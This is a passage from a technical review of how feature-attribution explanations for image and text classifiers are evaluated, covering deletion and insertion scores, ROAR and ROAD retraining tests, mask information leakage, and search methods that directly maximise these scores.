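The replacement rule can change how explanation methods rank against each other. Picard and colleagues (dated June 2024, published online December 2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images. Their replacement rules added noise, inserted a single value, shuffled or averaged nearby pixels, or kept part of the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods changed substantially from one rule to another, so changing the rule did not simply shift every method's score by the same amount.

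They trace the problem back to linear models. Suppose the output is $0.1x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and the input is $x_1 = 10$, $x_2 = 1$. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 0.5, so $x_1$ is more important. But adding the same amount of noise to either feature changes the output five times as much for $x_2$, so by that test $x_2$ is more important. According to their proofs, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best possible deletion score on a linear model when the rule inserts zeros, while plain gradient saliency gets the best score when the rule adds uniform noise. Neither rule is wrong, because they measure different things. Inserting zeros measures how much the output depends on a value being there, and adding noise measures how sensitive the output is to changes in that value.

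Insertion ranked methods much more consistently across 11 rules and 14,000 explanations. Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because 80% of the insertion score accumulates while the image is still strongly out-of-distribution. They conclude that insertion favors whichever method gets the network out of that region in the fewest steps. Most of the deletion score accumulates close to the real image, which supports the preference for deletion in *Making Sense of Dependence*, but deletion's rankings depended on the rule.

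*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), a smaller test, compared three methods on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and found a stable order. It scored each method by the insertion area minus the deletion area (higher is better).

| Replacement rule | Integrated gradients | RISE | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.138 | 0.266 | 0.429 |
| Zeros | 0.191 | 0.267 | 0.466 |
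| Blur | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.261 |

Ra-NEM is their own method, and its training maximizes this kind of score under all three rules, so its first place is weak evidence of how other methods would fare. In the other two columns, which are more informative, RISE stays ahead of integrated gradients, but its lead shrinks from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur. With 15 methods, many pairs would start out closer than that. The two papers are therefore easier to reconcile than they look, because a change of replacement rule can leave a large lead in place but may well erase a small one.

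### Confident predictions from meaningless remnants

Missingness bias makes a model change its prediction when it arguably shouldn't. Models also sometimes stay confident when almost none of the input is left, which can make sufficiency look better than it should.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes input reduction, which removes the least important word from an input, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats this for as long as the prediction stays the same. In one example, the model was given a paragraph on Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", which it answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. As a rationale, "did" would get a sufficiency of 0.78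 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is a better score than the entire question would get.

The study tested models that predate BERT on answering questions about paragraphs, judging how two sentences relate, and answering questions about images. The shortest reduced inputs averaged 1.5 to 2.3 words. People who saw the reduced inputs did much worse than people who saw the originals, scoring 31.72 rather than 80.58 on the paragraph questions and 40.60% rather than 76.11% accuracy on the image questions. When asked to choose between a reduced input and one with words removed at random, people split almost evenly on most of the tasks.

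Feng and colleagues argue that models remain overconfident as words are removed because training rewards them for putting a high probability on the right answer to a sensible question, but never for being unsure about a senseless one.

But some of that confidence may accurately reflect how the model works, because the program shortened only the question and the model still had the whole paragraph. In another example, the paragraph named the practice sites of two football teams, and the question was where the Broncos practiced. The method ranked "Broncos" as the least important word, and the model stayed confident without it. Feng and colleagues point out that this is a failure of the model, not of the explanation method, since the model really was ignoring the word. If a model mostly guesses the answer from the paragraph, almost any remnant of the question is "sufficient", and the score correctly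 indicates that the other words weren't needed. But the score still gives no reason to call "did" the basis of the answer.

Remnants that look meaningless to people can also contain information. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, made confident predictions with 95% of the image masked, even though people could recognize nothing in the rest. The paper also shows that the border pixels of ImageNet photographs are enough to train and test a classifier. A model that relies on such pixels is using a regularity in the dataset, even if an unintended one.

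Importance scores also changed as input reduction removed words. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, although the program had removed only a supposedly unimportant word in between. Deletion and comprehensiveness normally rank the features once, on the complete input, and keep that order. A poor score can therefore be partly due to a ranking that was right for the complete input but became outdated as features were removed.

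### Training the model on erased inputs

If models mishandle erased inputs because they never saw any in training, an obvious fix is to train on them. Feng and colleagues trained their models further to be as uncertain as possible on reduced inputs while still answering normal ones correctly. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed. After this training, the reduced inputs were longer, but only modestly so on two of the three tasks. On the third, questions about paragraphs, they grew from an average of 2.27 words to 4.97.

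Hase and colleagues instead add an erased copy of every training input, with the original label. Each copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. The same remaining tokens appear with different labels in different copies, so a model does best by predicting how often each label goes with them. If the tokens carry no information about the label, that prediction is the overall frequency of each label. This makes the method closer to Feng's approach than its use of the original labels may suggest.

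The models became much more robust to random erasure, with accuracy improving by up to 22.9 points for BERT on SNLI. The differences between replacement rules almost vanished, and the largest that Hase and colleagues mention is 2.23 points, between the attention mask and the zero vector with 80% of the tokens erased. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

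The scores changed too. The table shows the comprehensiveness, in percentage points, of the best explanation found by trying random sets of words. The search budget was the same for both kinds of BERT model.

| Dataset | Normal training | Training on erased inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | 35.29 | 22.19 |

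On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, comprehensiveness fell by 24.16 points, or 43% of its original value. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that out-of-distribution inputs had been inflating the scores. When a model responds erratically to erased text, a search can more easily find a set of words whose removal drops its confidence to near zero. The high score then reflects the model's instability more than the importance of the words. On this view, better explanation scores are not a good reason to prefer a normally trained model.

 

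Instability may not account for the whole fall. A model trained to answer from a fraction of the text learns to use secondary evidence, so removing any one set of words should affect its predictions less, even if no input is unlike its training data. The experiment can't separate this effect from the disappearance of erratic responses. Hase and colleagues' objection to Hooker, that a model trained on erased inputs is a different model, also applies here. The retrained model's scores describe how it uses words, and the normally trained model may use them differently. A bank that wants to check explanations of a model it already runs would have to replace the model first.

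The repair also works on images. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with half of the squares missing, its own LIME explanations beat the other three rankings. The same training barely changed the results for the vision transformer with dropped tokens, so that network could be evaluated without it.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, accept that training a model on masked inputs changes it, and propose deploying the changed model. They fine-tune RoBERTa with half of each batch intact and the other half masked at a random rate between 0% and 100%. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on complete inputs, though training took up to about twice as many epochs. When given only mask tokens, the new models were as accurate as always guessing the most common class, while normally fine-tuned models did worse.

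Madsen and colleagues also check whether masked inputs are still unusual for the model. They use a statistical test to compare the model's internal activations on these inputs with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. Masked inputs consistently passed only after the new fine-tuning, apart from a few datasets at 100% masking. Passing doesn't prove that an input is in-distribution, because it only means the test detected no difference.

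Madsen and colleagues compare the accuracy lost by masking the top-ranked tokens with the accuracy lost by masking random ones. They recalculate the ranking after each step, which accounts for the shifting importance that Feng and colleagues observed. On SST-2, occlusion did far better than integrated gradients, and one gradient method did worse than random. Occlusion's lead is not surprising, because it ranks words by masking them and the score is also based on masking. Madsen and colleagues believe that their fine-tuning makes occlusion more faithful, but they did not measure its faithfulness without fine-tuning because they consider the score invalid on ordinary models. The method also needs a model with a mask token, which most current chatbots lack. For models without one, they suggest saying in the prompt that parts of the text are redacted, but they leave this for later work.

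Sridhar and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. They leave the model frozen and add a small correction to its raw class scores $z$,

$$R(z) = Wz + b ,$$

which they fit so that the corrected prediction on an erased input matches the model's own prediction on the complete one. With two classes, this means learning only six numbers. It needs no access to the model's parameters, and they tried it on medical images, on medical questions with the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on tables. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations got better sufficiency scores with the correction than without it.

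That improvement is weak evidence of better explanations, because the correction is trained to keep the original prediction on erased inputs, which is what sufficiency rewards. The training target stays the same even when the prediction depended on the erased features, so the correction may also shrink genuine drops in confidence.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) tests whether evaluation scores rank explanations correctly. The researchers degraded an explanation method with increasing amounts of random noise, so they knew the correct order of the versions in advance. They report that their own score, designed to be robust to distribution shift, recovered that order consistently better than existing scores on images, time series and text. This is a more direct test than that of Madsen and colleagues, who check only that the masked inputs look normal to the model. The noise test assumes that the original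 explanations were faithful, because adding noise to an explanation no better than random doesn't make it worse. It also provides little evidence about how well the scores compare two different methods whose errors are not random.

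## Retraining after removal, and class information in the mask

One approach is to train a single model on randomly erased inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, instead trained new models for each explanation method they tested, using images that lacked the pixels the method ranked highest. They called this procedure ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Because the retrained models have been trained on images with gray patches, low accuracy probably means that the patches cover useful information.

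### How ROAR works

The procedure has five steps.

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Compute an attribution for every training and test image, and rank each image's pixels by it.
3. In every image, replace the top 10% of the pixels with the average color.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
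5. Repeat for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, and for every explanation method.

Lower accuracy means a better score. The baselines are two rankings that don't depend on the classifier, one random and one from a Sobel filter, which detects edges.

Hooker and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed flat until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

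The main experiment used ResNet-50 and three datasets: ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). Each combination of dataset, explanation method (18 in all) and share of pixels (five in all) had two altered versions, one that removed the top pixels and another that kept only those. This made 540 altered datasets. The model was trained five times on each, for 2,700 training runs in total.

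Classifiers retrained on images with 90% of the pixels randomly removed got 63.53% of ImageNet right, compared with 76.68% on intact images. A classifier that had not been retrained got 0.5% on the altered images. Most of its drop in accuracy therefore came from its inability to handle altered images rather than from the loss of information.

The table shows accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

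| Ranking | ImageNet (%) | Food-101 (%) | Birdsnap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient saliency | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

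The three common methods did worse than random numbers and an edge detector. The paper says they did worse than random at every share of pixels removed, although in its own figures guided backpropagation is slightly ahead of random at 10%. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than everything else.

Plain SmoothGrad averages the noisy gradients without squaring them. After 90% of the pixels in the bird photographs were removed using its rankings, retrained classifiers still scored 65.02%, almost as much as on intact photographs. This result looks especially odd because it seems unlikely that the remaining tenth of the pixels contained nearly everything a classifier needs to tell bird species apart.

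### Objections to retraining

Hase and colleagues' objection that retraining produces a different model applies to ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that a fall in accuracy is still informative, because it means the removed pixels were very likely useful to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the original model may have ignored the removed pixels, or other pixels may carry the same information.

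But ROAR can also reward an explanation that doesn't depend on the model at all. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with a small example, where the inputs are two coin flips and the label equals the first. If a model relies on the second coin, an attribution that correctly reports this gets a poor score, because a model retrained after the second coin is removed can still predict the label from the first. An attribution that always picks the first coin gets a perfect score for any model. ROAR measures which features are useful for predicting the label, and these may not be the ones the model uses.

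Redundant features can make a faithful attribution score badly, even when the model is good. Suppose a model labels "A superb, moving film" positive only because of "superb". A faithful attribution highlights that word, but after its removal a new model can learn to use "moving", and accuracy stays high. Hooker and colleagues tested removing several different shares of the features because they expected such cases to show a sharp drop in accuracy once the last redundant feature was gone.

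ROAR also can't evaluate an individual explanation. Accuracy is an average over a test set, so a hospital could learn whether a method does well on scans in general, but not whether the highlights on one patient's scan are right.

Finally, ROAR requires a lot of computation, and retraining is only part of it. An ordinary deletion test needs attributions for some test images, but ROAR also needs them for the training images. For ImageNet, integrated gradients with the 25 steps that Hooker and colleagues used takes about 33 million gradient computations before any retraining starts. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal shares with three repeats, which took 120 trainings, and had to use the small photographs of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have required too much computation.

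Researchers still use ROAR. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) ranks its new method first by ROAR, again on CIFAR-10. Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift.

### Recursive ROAR

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and tried to fix the redundancy problem. Their method, Recursive ROAR, masks the top 10% of the tokens, retrains the model, and computes new attributions from the retrained model before masking the next 10%. In the film review, it would mask "superb" first and then "moving", because the retrained model would rely on "moving" instead. On the artificial data from the original ROAR paper, with a linear model's weights as the explanation, Recursive ROAR matched the correct removal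 order exactly, but ordinary ROAR did not.

The paper condenses each curve into one number. Let $b_i$ be the model's performance after random masking at step $i$, $p_i$ its performance after masking by the explanation, and $b_I$ its performance with everything masked. With equal steps, the score is

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1} \bigl[(b_i - p_i) + (b_{i+1} - p_{i+1})\bigr]}{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1} \bigl[(b_i - b_I) + (b_{i+1} - b_I)\bigr]} .$$

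The score is the area between the random curve and the explanation's curve, as a share of the largest area possible. Suppose random masking of 0%, 50% and 100% of the tokens gives accuracies of 90, 70 and 50, and masking by the explanation gives 90, 60 and 50. The two areas are in the ratio 20 to 80, so the score is 25%. A score of zero means the explanation does no better than random masking.

Madsen and colleagues tested eight datasets with RoBERTa and with an older recurrent network. The datasets include IMDB, which contains film reviews, and bAbI-3, which contains artificial questions that require information from three sentences of a passage. These are some of the scores, in percent.

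| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, recurrent | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.1 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | 50.7 | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 34.0 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

No method was consistently best, and integrated gradients, which takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, was often no better. The recalculation mattered most for long documents. On hospital records that mention diabetes repeatedly in different ways, gradient attributions beat random masking only under Recursive ROAR.

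Recalculating the attributions further weakens the link to the original model, since every step after the first explains a newly trained model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they are evaluating a method on a type of model, not on a particular trained model. The masked fine-tuning that Madsen and colleagues proposed in 2023 avoids this problem by recalculating the attributions without repeatedly retraining the model.

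### How the mask gives away the class

Retraining also creates a new problem because the new classifier can learn from the position of the gray pixels, which the attribution determines for each image. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analyzed this information leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

In their example, slightly simplified, every picture consists of two squares. One square contains a dot, the other is white, and the class is "left" or "right" depending on where the dot is. A perfect attribution highlights the square with the dot, and ROAR paints that square gray. No dots remain, but the gray square is now where the dot was, so a new classifier can get 100% accuracy by looking for it. ROAR therefore records no loss of accuracy and gives a perfect attribution the worst possible score.

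Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$, measured here in bits. With two equally common classes, one bit is enough for perfect accuracy and zero bits leave only guessing. Values in between set limits on the accuracy without fixing it. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the record of which pixels went) and $x'$ the altered image. Then

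$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x') .$$

The left side determines how well a retrained classifier can do, so it represents the test result. On the right, the test is supposed to measure $I(C;x' \mid M)$, the information that the pixel values add for someone who already knows the mask. $I(C;M)$ is the information in the mask alone. $I(C;M \mid x')$ is the information that the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image.

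In the dot example, the remaining pixels are white in both classes, so their values add no information. The mask alone contains one bit. The gray square is visible in the picture, so the mask adds nothing to what the picture shows, and the total is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit. If the program painted the removed square white instead, all the pictures would be blank. The mask would then add a full bit to what the picture shows, and the total would be $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$. The attribution is the same in both cases, so the difference in the total comes only from the replacement rule.

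Masks leak a lot of class information on real photographs. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 masks alone. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, it got almost 80% right, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full photographs. This may well explain why plain SmoothGrad seemed to remove nothing important from the bird photographs. A small network could also identify almost perfectly which pixels had been replaced with a fixed color, so the mask was easy to recover from the altered image.

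A mask can leak class information only if it differs between inputs. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which applies ROAR to tables, averages the attributions over all rows and removes the same columns from every row. This mask can't reveal a row's class, but the test then evaluates only the average ranking. The leak can also occur without retraining. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that blacking out an object with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses or an obelisk, hurt accuracy less than a masking method that hides the outline better.

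### ROAD

Rong and colleagues propose filling the gaps so that the mask is hard to detect. Their method, noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbors. The four direct neighbors each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbors all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.5. Where neighbors are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, because a classifier could otherwise learn to detect pixels that are exact averages.

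They tested the rule by ranking eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 in different ways and using rank correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed color | Noisy linear |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
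| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The leak explains why the two removal orders disagreed. A mask that reveals the class raises the retrained model's accuracy in both orders. Higher accuracy worsens an explanation's score when the most important pixels are removed first and improves it when the least important are removed first. So with a fixed color, SmoothGrad on integrated gradients ranked worst of four related methods in the first order and best in the second. With the new rule, it ranked best in both.

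Since retraining no longer changed the rankings much, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the resulting method ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one explanation method then took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. They report similar findings on Food-101, for which they trained more than a thousand models.

Higher agreement doesn't prove that the rankings are right, because two tests can share a bias. Rong and colleagues also note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, as some methods may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. Averaging neighbors also restores some of what the program removed. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between directly neighboring pixels is 0.89, so averaging restores a single missing pixel almost unchanged, but not the middle of a large hole. This should favor attributions that highlight solid regions over scattered pixels.

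### Blurry maps score better

Song and colleagues (revised workshop version, 2026) found that both ROAR and ROAD have this bias. They first compared two ways of removing pixels at random from bird photographs. Removing half of the pixels individually left a retrained classifier with 70.99% accuracy, but removing half of the image as one rectangle left it with 28.15%. Neither method uses any information about the classifier, yet the rectangle counts as a far better explanation under ROAR.

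They then smoothed the maps from real attribution methods with two standard filters that use neither the classifier nor the image. Gaussian blur improved ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons and ROAD scores in 78. The comparisons cover three datasets, three shares of removed pixels and nine kinds of map, including the baseline maps. Across the unsmoothed methods, a simple measure of map blurriness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

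Song and colleagues prove that smoothing can't add information about the classifier, but it could still make a noisy map more accurate by averaging out errors, so a better score after smoothing may be deserved. This explanation doesn't apply to the random rectangle. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best-scoring methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, and this difference in shape may explain at least part of the two methods' lead.

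### Negative scores

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) offer another reason why common methods did worse than random. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with large negative scores stay longest. Those pixels count against the predicted class because they support another one, and they can be very informative.

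For example, part of a handwritten 7 looks like a 1, so an attribution may give that part a negative score, and it remains when the program removes the parts with positive scores. In a real 1, the same strokes have positive scores, so the program removes them. A remaining stroke that looks like a 1 is therefore a sign that the digit was a 7. Madsen and colleagues had described the same effect in text. If a program masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, the word now indicates a positive review. In one of their tests, RoBERTa's performance even rose slightly as they masked more words.

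Cai and colleagues reproduced the worse-than-random results and then reversed the test by keeping the highest-scoring pixels. The table shows retrained accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the pixels removed.

| Pixels removed | Random (%) | Gradient (%) | SmoothGrad (%) | Integrated gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 90% | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| Lowest-scoring 90% | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |

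All three methods look worse than random in the first row, where lower is better, and better than random in the second, where higher is better. Cai and colleagues conclude that keeping pixels is the fairer test. But class information leaking through the mask would also raise accuracy in both rows, and would produce nearly equal figures like SmoothGrad's. The comparison can't separate the accuracy that comes from the kept pixels from the accuracy that comes from their arrangement.

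Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores also removes those with large negative scores. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the scores, which gives the same ranking, moved the common methods from worse than random to slightly better than random. This supports the explanation based on signs, but it doesn't explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

To save time, Cai and colleagues also tested a version that adjusts only the classifier's final layer instead of retraining the whole model. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is 100 times faster and leaves most of the explained model unchanged. In this version, removing pixels by the size of their scores worked on handwritten digits but did not beat random removal on CIFAR-10 for any of the three methods.

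Integrated gradients came first on all three small datasets, as its theory predicts, which they count in favor of the keeping tests. On ImageNet with Swin-T, a type of vision transformer, integrated gradients did no better than random, and they attribute this to weaknesses of the method. They may be right, since they describe plausible ways for it to fail. But if a win for integrated gradients shows that the test works, a loss could equally mean that the test has failed. The results of Recursive ROAR also give little reason to expect integrated gradients to win everywhere.

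## Searching for the explanation that maximises the score

ROAR requires training new models, but most erasure scores can be computed from just the input, the explanation and the original model. A program that can run the model can score any number of candidate explanations and keep the one that scores best. Zhou and Shah ask why researchers don't do this. Researchers usually design an explainer around some idea of importance, such as sensitivity to small changes, and then report that it scores well. If the score measures how good an explanation is, it would be more direct to search for the best-scoring explanation.

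### Solvable scores

Let $m$ be a score, with its sign arranged so that higher is better, and let $x$ be an input of $L$ words. An explanation $e^*$ solves the score if

$$m(x,e^*) \ge m(x,e) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathbb{R}^L .$$

Zhou and Shah call this property of erasure scores solvability. Computing an erasure score requires no hidden information such as test labels, so an explainer can score an explanation before returning it. They contrast this with testing predictions, where a classifier can't maximize its accuracy this way because it has no access to the test labels.

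Occlusion already maximises one score, the deletion rank correlation. This score is computed by removing each word on its own, recording how far the output falls, and taking the rank correlation between these falls and the attribution. Occlusion uses these same falls as its attribution, so its rank correlation is 1, the maximum.

A poor explanation can still get a perfect correlation. On "A superb, moving film", occlusion gives every word zero, so the correlation is undefined. If removing "film" lowered the output by 0.01, occlusion would rank "film" first and get a perfect correlation, although the prediction depends almost entirely on "superb" and "moving".

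With two classes, occlusion also gets the best possible score on whether removing the top word changes the predicted class. If removing some word pushes the confidence in that class below 0.5, then removing the word that lowers it most does too. With three or more classes, occlusion can miss a word whose removal would change the prediction, because removing that word may lower the confidence less but raise one rival class more.

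### Beam search

To take account of redundant words as well, Zhou and Shah chose comprehensiveness minus sufficiency as their target. The original confidence cancels out of this difference. If $r_l$ stands for the top $l$ words, what remains is

$$\Delta(x,e) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(r_l) - f(x \setminus r_l)\bigr].$$

Each term depends only on the words in the first $l$ places, so a program can score a partial ranking. Beam search uses this to build the ranking one place at a time.

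1. Try every word in first place and compute the term for $l=1$.
2. Keep the $B$ best partial rankings, where $B$ is the beam size.
3. Extend each of them with every unused word, add the next term, and again keep the best $B$.
4. Repeat until every word has a place, then output the best ranking.

In the earlier example, "superb acting but dull", putting "superb" first contributes 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, which is the confidence for "superb" alone minus the confidence for the other three words. Putting "dull" first contributes 0.20 − 0.91 = −0.71. A beam of one would drop the ranking that starts with "dull" at this step, while a wider beam keeps some rankings that start badly in case they improve later. A sentence of 19 words has $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ complete rankings, but a beam of one examines only 190 partial rankings and a beam of 100 examines about 15,700, so the search may miss the true maximum.

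The search only ranks the words, so a user can't tell whether the first word matters slightly more than the second or far more. A final step shifts the ranks up or down, without changing the order, so that their signs match those of the occlusion scores as closely as possible.

Zhou and Shah tested beam search with a beam of 100 on film reviews from SST-2 and a RoBERTa classifier.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
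|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |

Beam search came first on both scores with a single ranking, so doing well on one did not require giving up much on the other. It took 4.37 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. With a beam size of one, it took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME, with a comprehensiveness of 0.717 and a sufficiency of 0.020.

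### Random search beats LIME

Hase and colleagues found in 2021 that even a very crude search can beat a standard explainer. For each dataset, they used BERT models with ten random seeds and 500 test inputs. They typically limited every method to 1,000 passes through the model per explanation.

Their random search draws sets of words of the permitted size, scores each set, and keeps the best. It uses no theory of what makes a word important. Their parallel local search makes ten separate runs. Each run starts from a random set, tries a similar set it has not tried before, and moves to it only if the score improves.

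The table shows sufficiency in percentage points, where lower is better. The last three columns are for models that Hase and colleagues trained on both complete and erased inputs.

| Dataset | LIME | Random search | Parallel local search | LIME (erased training) | Random search (erased training) | Parallel local search (erased training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.00 | −1.54 | −1.65 | 27.08 | 15.38 | 14.16 |
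| BoolQ | 2.15 | −0.58 | −1.17 | −1.56 | −2.51 | −3.52 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.07 | −17.05 | −20.76 | −14.92 | −12.69 | −20.33 |
| FEVER | −0.24 | −1.51 | −2.04 | 0.39 | −1.24 | −3.66 |
| MultiRC | −5.20 | −7.42 | −10.17 | −5.90 | −5.97 | −9.77 |

Random search beat LIME in nine of the ten comparisons, and parallel local search did best in all ten. On comprehensiveness, LIME beat random search in seven of ten, but parallel local search did best in nine. Parallel local search had its largest lead on BoolQ with normal training, where it scored 72.78 points, compared with 55.78 for random search and 52.02 for LIME.

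But the comparison favors the searches. LIME produces one ranking, which the evaluation cuts off at 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, so each smaller set is contained in the larger ones. The searches choose a new set for each size, and do so separately for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In the review "fine, not bad", the best single word might be "fine" and the best pair "not bad". Only a separate search for each size can find both. Some of random search's lead may come from this easier task. Beam search doesn't have this advantage, because it also has to produce one ranking, and it still beat LIME.

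The searches may also exploit the model's erratic responses to out-of-distribution inputs. Consistent with this, random search's sufficiency on SNLI worsened by 16.92 points after the model was trained on erased inputs, though it changed little on the other datasets. Random search still beat LIME on four of the five datasets after that training, so out-of-distribution inputs can't account for all of its lead.

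### Networks trained on the curves

A search has to start over for every input. Two methods from 2026 instead use the deletion and insertion scores to train a second neural network, which can output a saliency map for a new image in one pass.

Ra-NEM, by Møller and colleagues, attaches a small network to a classifier whose parameters stay fixed. Each training step picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ pixels that the small network ranks highest (after adding noise to the ranking), and replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred copy of the image. It then adjusts the small network so that the classifier stays confident in its original class. The insertion area is the average confidence over all values of $k$, so the average confidence at a few random values is an unbiased estimate of it.

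Beam search directly optimized the equivalent text scores in 2022, so Møller and colleagues' statement that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly optimized the insertion or deletion curve before is wrong as a general claim. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) describes still earlier image methods whose objectives directly target evaluations of this kind, although those methods look for one good mask rather than a full ranking. For vision transformers, *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) searches for the patch order that gives the best scores for each image. At most, Ra-NEM could be the first network trained on the curves.

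The deletion formula that Møller and colleagues print also doesn't match the sentence that introduces it. The sentence describes the usual order, in which the most important features are removed first. But with $d$ features, step $i$ of the printed formula keeps the $d-i$ most important ones, so it removes the least important first. On "superb acting but dull", the first step of the printed formula leaves "superb acting but", while ordinary deletion leaves "acting but dull". The paper then derives that the deletion area is one minus the insertion area if both use the same replacement rule, and that optimizing one optimizes the other. This holds for the printed formula but not for ordinary deletion, because almost all of the inputs in ordinary deletion differ from those in the printed formula.

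The training has the same limitation, because it only keeps the top pixels and never removes them. The evaluation seems to use ordinary deletion, since the paper's score of 0.568 for RISE on ResNet50 (insertion minus deletion) is close to the 0.619 from RISE's original results. If so, Ra-NEM was partly evaluated on a score it had not been trained on, which makes its results somewhat more impressive. It also did well on another test of this kind, which measures how much of the image has to be set to zero before the predicted class changes. On ResNet50, this was 16.8% for Ra-NEM and 24.2% for RISE.

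Although Ra-NEM was trained on the insertion-minus-deletion score, it did not always score best. It came first on ResNet50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, but fifth on VGG16, an older convolutional network, with 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest that this is because Ra-NEM predicts a map without testing it on the image, whereas most of the other methods query the classifier for each image. Ra-NEM's main advantage is speed, as it takes 0.004 seconds per image compared with 12.8 for RISE.

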